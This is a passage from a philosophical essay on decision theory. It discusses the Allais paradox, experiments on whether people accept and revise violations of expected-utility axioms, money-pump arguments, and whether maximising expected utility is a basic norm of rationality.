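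The opposite pattern, B and C, tends to appear when the risky lottery divides its probability equally between the highest and lowest prizes. In Allais's version, by contrast, ten balls pay 500 million for every one that pays nothing. In an earlier paper, *Now you see it, now you don't* (2015), Blavatskyy and colleagues argued that experimenters can make the paradox appear, disappear or reverse by changing the numbers.

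This doesn't make expected utility an accurate description of people's choices, because choosing B and C also violates the sure-thing principle. It is a problem for anyone who wants to accommodate Allais's choices with a single explanation based on regret or caution, because that explanation must also cover why people switch to the opposite violation when the numbers change.

Economists also disagree about how to separate preferences from slips. Many people who prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000 also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This is the common-ratio effect, which Allais also described. The second pair divides both chances by four, so for an EU maximiser the difference in expected utility is only a quarter as large, and she may slip more often. If she prefers the $3,000 option in both pairs but picks it 90% of the time in the first and 60%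 in the second, slips alone will make her choose $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000 in 0.9·0.4 = 36% of cases, and the reverse in only 0.1·0.6 = 6%.

For this reason, McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and others compared how people valued such lotteries, not how they chose between them, and found no systematic common-ratio effect. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that tests based on valuations are also biased. They propose a stricter test using pairs of choices, prove that it is unbiased under common models of random choice, and find that the effect is still very common in existing data.

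Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main cause of the paradoxes. Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, repeated Kahneman and Tversky's classic problems with people of more varied numerical ability and found the paradoxes more often among those who were better with numbers.

Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) trace the Allais choices to a dislike of receiving nothing, and find little or no evidence that certainty itself attracts people. Assigning a very low utility to receiving nothing can't explain the choices, because they contradict expected utility whatever utilities the prizes have. But a defender of expected utility could count exposure to the chance of getting nothing as part of an outcome. The defender should then expect the pattern to fade when the worst prize is a small sum instead of nothing.

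### Do people think they have made a mistake?

We can't tell from these rates whether the choices are irrational. Savage broke his own axiom and then corrected himself, which suggests that we could investigate by showing people their violations and seeing what they do.

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them violate principles of rational choice, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. People in such a conversation may change their answers because they are persuaded or because they defer to an expert who plainly has a view. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for and against their choices in Allais's and Ellsberg's problems. Few people changed their choices, which suggests that neither embarrassment nor Savage's reasoning had much effect on them.

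Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, point out that both experiments asked only about particular decisions. Their own experiment asked people about the axioms in general first. The 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They saw each axiom as a rule, with coloured circles standing for lotteries, and decided whether to let it choose for them. Someone who accepted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Someone who declined would make that choice herself.
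2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to produce violations.
3. They saw each violation of a rule they had accepted, and could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing.

Any stage of the experiment could determine what participants were paid. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you get C over A", to check whether people would accept every rule they were shown.

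About 85% of subjects accepted each axiom and about 10% accepted its opposite. But subjects who accepted an axiom did not obey it more often. They violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who declined it, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Rule they accepted and broke | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Kept both | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
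| Property α | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Branch independence is the sure-thing principle applied to lotteries with known probabilities, so the choices in the Allais paradox violate it. No participant who violated branch independence gave it up, but there were only 22 violations, all from one question.

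In a 2019 working paper, *When Choices are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes. The published article is rightly more cautious, because people corrected their choices in just under half of all cases, and in only a third of those involving independence, the axiom that matters most for expected utility.

Accepting a rule in the abstract is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the subjects didn't know which lotteries the rule would apply to. Someone who thought independence was nearly always right might have accepted it to save effort, without considering a case like Allais's.

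### The rule and its opposite

Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment online with 500 people, testing only independence and its opposite. This time 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted the opposite. When people had broken the rule they accepted, they responded in almost exactly the same way whichever rule it was:

| Rule they accepted and broke | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Kept both | Other |
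|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its opposite | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

The opposite of independence says that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should prefer a coin toss between a banana and a coffee to one between an apple and a coffee. This is a terrible rule, so if people change their choices to fit it as readily as they do to fit independence, their revisions are weak evidence that independence appeals to them. They may just want to stand by a rule they have accepted, or think that the experimenter wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online subjects answered less carefully, and people who understood the instructions better were more likely to accept independence. The stronger evidence for the axiom is therefore that three times as many people initially accepted it as accepted its opposite.

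The online subjects also took a test of cognitive reflection, which uses problems with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and gave up the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and gave up the axiom in 30%. We would expect the opposite pattern if careful thought led people to the axiom, though this is a correlation in one experiment.

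Experimenters can avoid recommending a rule by not mentioning one. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked people about investing for retirement, describing the same decision in several ways that should lead to the same answer if the axioms hold. They then pointed out conflicting answers and let people reconsider them over more than one round. However, as Nielsen and Rehbeck note, people never see the axioms themselves, so we don't learn whether they accept them as principles for other decisions.

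Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, re-examined Slovic and Tversky's question with real incentives. Their 147 subjects made Allais-type choices in a test of whether preaching the sure-thing principle would lead people to obey it. Preaching makes the argument for the axiom explicit, but it also makes the preacher's preferred answer obvious.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only what people accept, not whether they are right to accept it. A quarter of the online subjects accepted the opposite of independence, but that doesn't settle whether independence is correct. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that if people violate the axioms intentionally and regard this as rational, EU may not be an adequate norm. Those people might also be wrong, just as subjects who revised their choices might have been right the first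 time. But the experiments are relevant if a defender of EU says that the axioms are obvious on reflection, because that is a claim about what people think when they reflect.

### Absorbing a choice that someone takes back

These results also bear on whether to redescribe a violation as maximising or call it an error. Suppose a woman makes Allais's choices, and a defender represents her as maximising by saying that she minds running a risk she could have avoided. She then sees her choices next to the axiom and changes D to C. If she really minded the risk, seeing the axiom gave her no reason to stop minding it. Unless she is only trying to please the experimenter, her first answers were a mistake by her own standards, and the defender has constructed a utility function for a preference she doesn't want. A constructivist must decide whether to build her utilities from the original choices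 or the revised ones. Ordinary utilities for money may fit the revised choices without any redescription.

If she gives up the axiom instead, the defender can't cite her own judgement as evidence that her choices are mistaken. He may still fit them to the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail, but then he has to admit that she has rejected it for outcomes described only as sums of money, and that he is defending it only for the more detailed ones.

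A defender who redescribes outcomes should expect some people to keep both the axiom and the choices that break it. Such a person may agree that only the differences between two options should matter, and still think that getting nothing after turning down a sure fortune is worse than just getting nothing. For her, those choices don't break the axiom. But someone who was tired or hadn't understood the explanation would give the same response. In a version of the experiment where making one's own choice cost $1, subjects left 33% of violations unchanged at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last, so tiredness probably accounts for some of these cases.

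To find out which it is, we could ask her what makes the two outcomes different and then offer her lotteries without that difference. If she says regret, for example, we could arrange that she never learns what the other option would have paid. If she still makes Allais's choices, regret doesn't explain them. A defender of expected utility who skips this step and redescribes the outcomes to fit all 96 violations of independence in the laboratory would attribute to people about 33 preferences that they later took back.

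## Whether maximising expected utility is a basic norm of practical reason

A woman who changes her answers after seeing the independence axiom has corrected a mistake only if she should have obeyed the axiom. Defenders of the maximising model often go further and treat maximising expected utility (EU) as a basic norm, meaning that it binds every agent, whatever she wants, and doesn't derive from any other norm. "Take an umbrella when rain is likely" isn't basic, because it doesn't apply to people who enjoy getting wet, and it applies to everyone else only because an umbrella is a means to staying dry.

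### Means, coherence and maximising

When we call a choice irrational, we may have any of these norms in mind:

- Take the means that your ends require.
- Keep your preferences coherent, which for EU theory means obeying its axioms.
- Choose the option with the highest expected utility.

A person can have coherent preferences and still fail to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe a man called Jones with a glass of aged malt whisky in front of him. Drinking it has the highest expected utility for him, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. A puritan could have the same preferences, so they may be coherent. Yet Jones isn't maximising expected utility or taking the means to what he most wants.

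A person can break an axiom of expected utility theory without neglecting any means to her ends. In an example from *Rational Choice* (Sugden, 1991), Jane has to choose between £10 for certain and a 1 in 1,024 chance of £15,000, and she can't tell which she prefers. Raising the sure sum to £10.01 doesn't help, although she certainly prefers £10.01 to £10. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, which breaks the completeness axiom. But she wants both prizes and can't pursue one without giving up the other, so the norm about means leaves her choice open.

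Wallace and Kiesewetter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, report that many philosophers find the norm of taking the means to our ends the least controversial, because we can apply it without judging anyone's ends. But they point out that it is still an objective norm, since it applies to us whether or not we want to follow it. Jean Hampton, in *The Authority of Reason*, also argues that we can't understand instrumental reasons without appealing to objective authority. So someone who rejects all objective norms must reject this one too.

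The norm of taking the means to one's ends would be hard to derive from anything else. Suppose a man wants to catch a train, knows that he has to leave now, and doesn't see why that is a reason to leave. Giving him a second desire, to take the means to his ends, wouldn't help, because he wouldn't see why that desire was a reason to do anything either. James Dreier used a similar argument in 1997 to claim a special status for the norm. If maximising expected utility were simply taking the best means to one's ends, it might share that status.

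### Hampton's argument

Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, distinguishes two accounts of what EU theory has to do with reason. David Gauthier took it to put into practice the idea that reason only finds means to ends. On the other account, which Hampton finds in Savage, the theory describes the form our reasoning should take and isn't instrumental. We can set out the case against both accounts in six steps:

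1. A purely instrumental theory takes a person's ends as given and assesses only how she pursues them.
2. The axioms also assess her preferences, including preferences about what she wants for its own sake.
3. So EU theory isn't purely instrumental.
4. If it is a theory of coherent preference instead, its axioms must describe what coherence requires.
5. But some people who break the axioms have preferences that seem entirely reasonable.
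6. So it isn't a satisfactory theory of coherent preference either.

Sugden's reading of Hume supports the second step. For Hume, a desire is open to rational criticism only if it rests on a false belief. If Herb cared about the shares for their own sake, his preferences for Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat might not rest on any false belief. The axioms would still require him to give up one of these preferences.

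Dreier and others who regard the axioms as thin conditions of consistency can reply that this isn't a criticism of Herb's ends. He may keep any two of the three preferences, just as logic lets someone with contradictory beliefs choose which to abandon. This reply is most convincing for transitivity. Whichever shares Herb ends up with, he would rather have had one of the others, so one of his preferences is always frustrated. Rhoda, whose risk function leads her to make Allais's choices, can have her favourite option in both, so if her preferences are inconsistent, it must be in some other sense.

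Hampton returned to the fifth step in *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998). By then Hampton had developed a defence of the theory as "global" instrumental reasoning, which concerns how to satisfy one preference when you have many others. Hampton concludes that the defence fails, because people consistently break the axioms and some of their violations seem intuitively reasonable. Hampton attributes the failure to the theory's structure, which is "too consequentialist". Its formula values an option only by the outcomes it may lead to, so it does not separately count a person's concern for how the chances are arranged.

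The defender can include whatever the agent cares about in the outcomes, but Sugden shows that this creates a further problem. Savage's proof assumes that any outcome can be attached to any state, and that the agent can be offered a choice between any two of the resulting options. It uses such choices to measure utility, for example by comparing an outcome with a gamble between something better and something worse. But "nothing, after turning down a sure 100 million" can't result from a choice in which nobody offered a sure 100 million, so Savage's proof no longer gives utilities to outcomes described this way. (Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory doesn't need this freedom, though it determines probabilities and utilities less precisely.) Redescribing outcomes to save the rule from a counterexample may therefore also remove the rule's best-known justification.

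### Being a maximiser and looking like one

That justification has a gap even without redescription. The usual argument is that our preferences ought to obey the axioms, that anyone whose preferences obey them can be represented as maximising expected utility, and that we therefore ought to maximise it. As Meacham and Weisberg point out, it follows only that we ought to be *representable* as maximising. Someone can be representable as a maximiser without being one, just as a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller.

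Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences obey the axioms. A blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, but these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

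The argument from representation theorems needs the premise that the probabilities and utilities a theorem assigns someone are her actual degrees of belief and strengths of desire. Meacham and Weisberg think a defender can't usefully supply this premise. If it is a factual claim about people whose preferences obey every axiom, we have no evidence for it, because real people don't seem to have such preferences. If it is true by definition, then everyone who has utilities already maximises, and anyone who breaks an axiom has no utilities to maximise, so the norm would apply only to people who couldn't break it.

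The defender could settle for saying that we should behave *as if* we were maximising expected utility, but this means only that our preferences should obey the axioms, which he assumed at the start.

David Christensen tried to repair the argument with a second norm, that you should prefer to stake a prize on whichever of two events you are more confident of. This is plausible, but it requires only that your degrees of belief put events in the right order. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula that turns probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 3/4 into −1, 0 and 2. Someone with these numbers as her degrees of belief could make exactly the same bets as an EU maximiser, although the numbers aren't probabilities and she follows a different rule.

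### Constructed utility and real utility

A constructivist about utility can accept much of this, since she takes the norm of maximising to be just the norm of coherence in different words. The chapter *Risk* points out that we still have to explain why rationality requires anyone to satisfy the axioms.

That norm isn't trivial, since Herb breaks it, but it gives less advice than people expect from a rule about maximising. Meacham and Weisberg note that being told to have *some* probabilities and utilities doesn't tell you which option to take, because every option is best for some combination of them. Sugden makes the same point about Savage's theory, which can be used to judge whether two decisions are consistent with each other but not whether either is right by itself.

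The realist can say more about a single choice, but the axioms don't support what he says. Suppose a woman's desire for money is exactly proportional to the amount, but she always ranks gambles by the average of the square roots of their prizes. Offered £30 for certain or an even chance of £0 or £100, she compares √30 ≈ 5.5 with 0.5·√0 + 0.5·√100 = 5 and takes the £30. Her preferences obey every axiom because she maximises the expectation of a function, the square root of the prize, but that function doesn't measure her desires. Measured by her desires, the gamble is worth 50 and the sure sum 30, so the realist has to say that she chose wrongly, and he needs an argument that doesn't rely on her being incoherent.

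He might appeal to the long run. If she faces this choice a hundred times and always takes the £30, she will have £3,000. If she always gambles, she can expect about £5,000, with about a 1 in 60,000 chance of ending up with less than £3,000. That is a good reason to gamble if she will face many such choices, but a poor one if she is making a single large decision, such as whether to sell her house to start a business.

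Thalos (2017), in *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, thinks EU theory is missing something, because a good means has to work together with a person's other decisions over her life, whereas the theory evaluates her options one decision at a time. For example, someone who plans to skip brushing her teeth tonight should consider what that will do to her habit. But a maximiser can include the effect on her habit among the outcomes of skipping, so this example isn't a problem for EU theory.

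Thalos also defends Samuelson's colleague, who refused one favourable bet but would have taken a hundred. Thalos objects that Samuelson's proof assumes the colleague can stop partway through the series. The proof doesn't need that assumption, because if someone would always refuse a single bet, taking the hundredth lowers his expected utility however the first 99 turn out. But it remains an open question why a sensible person should have to evaluate the series this way.

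The realist can also appeal to Pettigrew's argument that an option's value should be an accurate estimate of how good it will turn out to be, though Buchak rejects its measure of accuracy. Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it derives the EU rule from something else, such as ending up with more of what you want or estimating accurately, so the rule would be a sound norm but not a basic one.

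A realist must also decide which desires count. Wallace and Kiesewetter distinguish a version of the maximising model that counts only your present preferences from one that counts all the preferences you will ever have. If a woman of thirty doesn't care whether she is poor at seventy, the first version lets her save nothing. The second requires her to save, but it assumes that her future desires give her reasons now. Derek Parfit asked why, if she has to count desires she doesn't have yet, she may ignore other people's desires.

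Some realists take utility to measure how good outcomes are, rather than how much anyone wants them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book, describes this proposal as one way to use decision theory to assess choices unlike any the agent has faced. Bermúdez objects that it can't guide action, because we can't use the facts about what is better directly in our reasoning.

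Meacham and Weisberg would defend the norm more modestly, as philosophers defend principles in ethics, by listing its advantages and disadvantages and comparing it with our considered judgements about cases. This doesn't require deriving the norm from anything, but it makes Allais's choices and the other counterexamples more important, because judgements about cases become part of the evidence for the norm.

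### Money pumps

Someone who wants to justify the axioms without relying on intuition can appeal to money pumps, like the series of trades that would have left Maurice at home with less money. Suppose Herb owns Fiat shares and would pay at least £1 to exchange any holding for one he prefers. A dealer offers him three trades:

| Herb gives up | Herb receives | Total he has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat shares and £1 | Volkswagen shares | £1 |
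| Volkswagen shares and £1 | Renault shares | £2 |
| Renault shares and £1 | Fiat shares | £3 |

Herb is back where he started and £3 poorer. Yasgur (2011) explains in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* that the dealer can repeat the cycle for as long as losing money doesn't change Herb's preferences.

Herb can protect himself by looking ahead. If he knows about all three offers, he realises that after accepting the Renault shares he would pay again to swap them for Fiat shares. He prefers Volkswagen to Fiat, so he refuses the second trade and loses only the £1 he paid for shares he wanted.

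But Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2020 how to exploit people who look ahead. In a version for Herb, who now owns no shares, the dealer offers him Fiat shares immediately for a £1 fee. If he waits, he can have Renault shares without a fee. If he waits again, he can choose between Volkswagen and Fiat, also without a fee. Herb reasons backwards from the last stage, where he would take Volkswagen over Fiat. Waiting at the middle stage would therefore lead to Volkswagen, so he would take Renault there instead. That makes his first choice one between Fiat with the fee and Renault without it, and he pays for Fiat, even though he could have had the same shares without a fee by waiting twice.

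Herb can escape this trap only by choosing resolutely, as Rhoda could when she accepted the gift and the information. He would have to wait twice and then take Fiat, even though by then he prefers Volkswagen. The argument also assumes that "Fiat shares" are the same outcome at every stage. People like Maurice, who thinks it cowardly to refuse the mountains, would dispute that.

If the problem with circular preferences is that they cost Herb money, he has no reason to change them when no dealer is around. Defenders of the money-pump argument usually reply that the losses only reveal a fault that was already there. That may be true, but then the fault is the inconsistency itself, and the argument doesn't explain why inconsistency is a fault.

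The argument is weaker against incomplete preferences. Suppose Jane has £10.01. She may exchange it for the chance of £15,000, since she prefers neither to the other, and then exchange that chance for £10. She has lost a penny for nothing, as the house seller lost $1,000. But her preferences don't require her to make both trades. She can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than what she has already given up, without deciding how much the chance is worth.

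Another argument for completeness is that we can force Jane to choose. If she will lose everything she owns unless she picks one of the two options, she will pick one, and we can call that her preference. According to Yasgur, the economist Michael Mandler objects that "preference" means a choice in this argument, but in money-pump arguments it means a judgement about what would leave the person better off. Jane's choices are complete, but we have no reason to think that they must be transitive. Her judgements should perhaps be transitive, but she has no judgement about these two options. On Mandler's view, rationality can justify completeness or transitivity, but not both under the same meaning of "preference".

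Sugden tentatively suggests another way to understand Savage's demand for completeness. On this reading, when a rational person chooses, she commits herself to reasons that settle the choice, and two of her choices are inconsistent if no single set of reasons could settle both. Someone with complete preferences would then have reasons for everything she did. This is an attractive ideal, but Sugden leaves open whether anyone can attain it, and Jane's failure to attain it seems less serious than an inconsistency.

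The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a weaker requirement, that it should be possible to fill the gaps in someone's preferences without breaking the other axioms. Jane meets it, because we could rank the chance of £15,000 above both sums or below both. Herb doesn't, because his preferences have no gaps to fill and already break one of those axioms. This keeps most of the appeal of coherence without requiring anyone to have a view about everything.

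### Is there any reason to be coherent?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* begins from the distinction between what a person has reason to do and whether her attitudes fit together. This distinction creates a problem for all the axioms.

Suppose a man intends to cheat an elderly neighbour out of her savings and knows he must forge her signature to do it. It would be absurd to say that his plan gives him a reason to forge it. Many philosophers therefore give the norm about means a wider scope, so that it requires him either to take the means or to give up the end. But he would still comply with that norm if he forged the signature. Everything that matters seems to favour giving up the plan, and it isn't clear what good it would do for him to achieve coherence by forging the signature instead.

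In 2005 Niko Kolodny argued that we have no reason to be coherent as such. Some philosophers have since concluded that coherence is only a side effect of responding correctly to reasons. That would fit Herb as first described, when he wanted only a high return. His evidence about future returns supports some ranking of the three companies, and if he followed that ranking, his preferences would be transitive even if he never thought about transitivity.

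This explanation works less well for tastes. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no evidence shows which preference she should drop, because each would be acceptable without the other two. Yet the three together seem wrong. We could treat coherence as a requirement independent of reasons, but Wallace and Kiesewetter think this position may be unstable. If coherence has nothing to do with what we have reason to do, it is hard to see why we should mind being called incoherent.

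For a constructivist, maximising expected utility is just coherence, so Kolodny's question applies to it. Suppose we tell Rhoda that her choices violate the sure-thing principle, and she asks why she should care. If we say that she might lose a gift by refusing information, we appeal to her interest in the gift. If we say that the principle is part of being rational, she can ask why she should care about that.

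### When the model cannot absorb a case

Wallace and Kiesewetter's cautious inference, from a failure to accommodate the counterexamples to doubt about maximising as a basic norm, needs three premises:

1. Some conduct doesn't maximise expected utility under any acceptable description.
2. That conduct is rational.
3. If maximising were a basic norm, conduct that broke it would be irrational.

The first premise does not by itself count against EU theory. The theory can't accommodate Herb's preferences if we describe his shares simply as shares, and nobody treats this as an objection. A norm that nobody could violate would have no content, so a defender of the theory should hope that there is some conduct it can't accommodate.

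So most of the dispute is about the second premise, which is more plausible in some cases than in others. When the student knows that the library is worth 10 and the café 11, even Bratman thinks she should go to the café. The hero who asks for £1 million while sincerely ranking £2 million and a biscuit higher is more controversial, and Tucker and the critics of satisficing have reached a stalemate over him. A defender of expected-utility maximisation can call either of them irrational without weakening the position, provided the reason is not just that they break the rule.

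Jane is plainly rational, but her case shows only that the norm needs a condition. A defender could say that you must take the best option only when your preferences determine one. A conditional norm can still be basic. "Keep your promises" binds everyone, although it requires nothing of a person who hasn't made any. The same condition allows for the house seller who doesn't know what a week's delay is worth to her, and for the self-torturer who has no exact view about money and pain. If very few people's preferences were determinate, the norm would rarely guide anyone's choices.

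The condition doesn't exclude Rhoda, because her preferences are complete and transitive and always determine a best option. If she is rational and we don't count her attitude to risk as part of the outcomes, she is a counterexample to maximising even in the restricted form. Savage would have told her to revise her preferences. The experiments don't settle whether he or Rhoda is right, since people who broke the independence axiom revised their choices to fit it in only about a third of cases.

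A defender could also deny the third premise. A norm can be basic without being decisive. The duty to keep promises might be basic, for example, even if you should break a promise to save a life. Perhaps Rhoda has some reason to maximise expected utility and a stronger reason to secure the 100 million. But the defender would then have to say what the stronger reason is and why it isn't already included in her utilities.

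Even if the argument succeeds against the EU rule in Rhoda's case, it doesn't count against the other two norms, because she takes the means her ends require, has transitive preferences, and never prefers a single option that does worse in every state. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) rejects the arguments that people like Rhoda end up badly off by their own standards, and concludes that instrumental rationality is more permissive than EU theory in this way. Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action II*, would instead base the whole theory on taking the means to one's ends.

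### When it can

Even if every reasonable choice turns out to be maximising, it doesn't follow that maximising is the norm that makes it reasonable. The house seller who pays £2,000 for each new offer and accepts the first of £180,000 or more maximises the money she can expect to have left. She is also satisficing, with an aspiration level of £180,000, and taking a sensible means to her end. All three descriptions fit her conduct equally well. She should stop at £180,000 because a higher or lower threshold would leave her with less money on average, and she wants money. Saying that a utility function fits what she does adds nothing to this reason.

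In other cases, a utility function fits people's choices only because it has been adjusted to match them. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. A defender can represent them as maximising expected utility by counting the pleasure of a good bargain as part of the utility of the cheaper groceries. Meacham and Weisberg object that if utility includes every habit and impulse that affects a choice, it is just the part of preference that belief doesn't explain. Such a utility function can't help a shopper decide whether she ought to make the trip for the computer, because the defender will assign her whichever function fits what she does.
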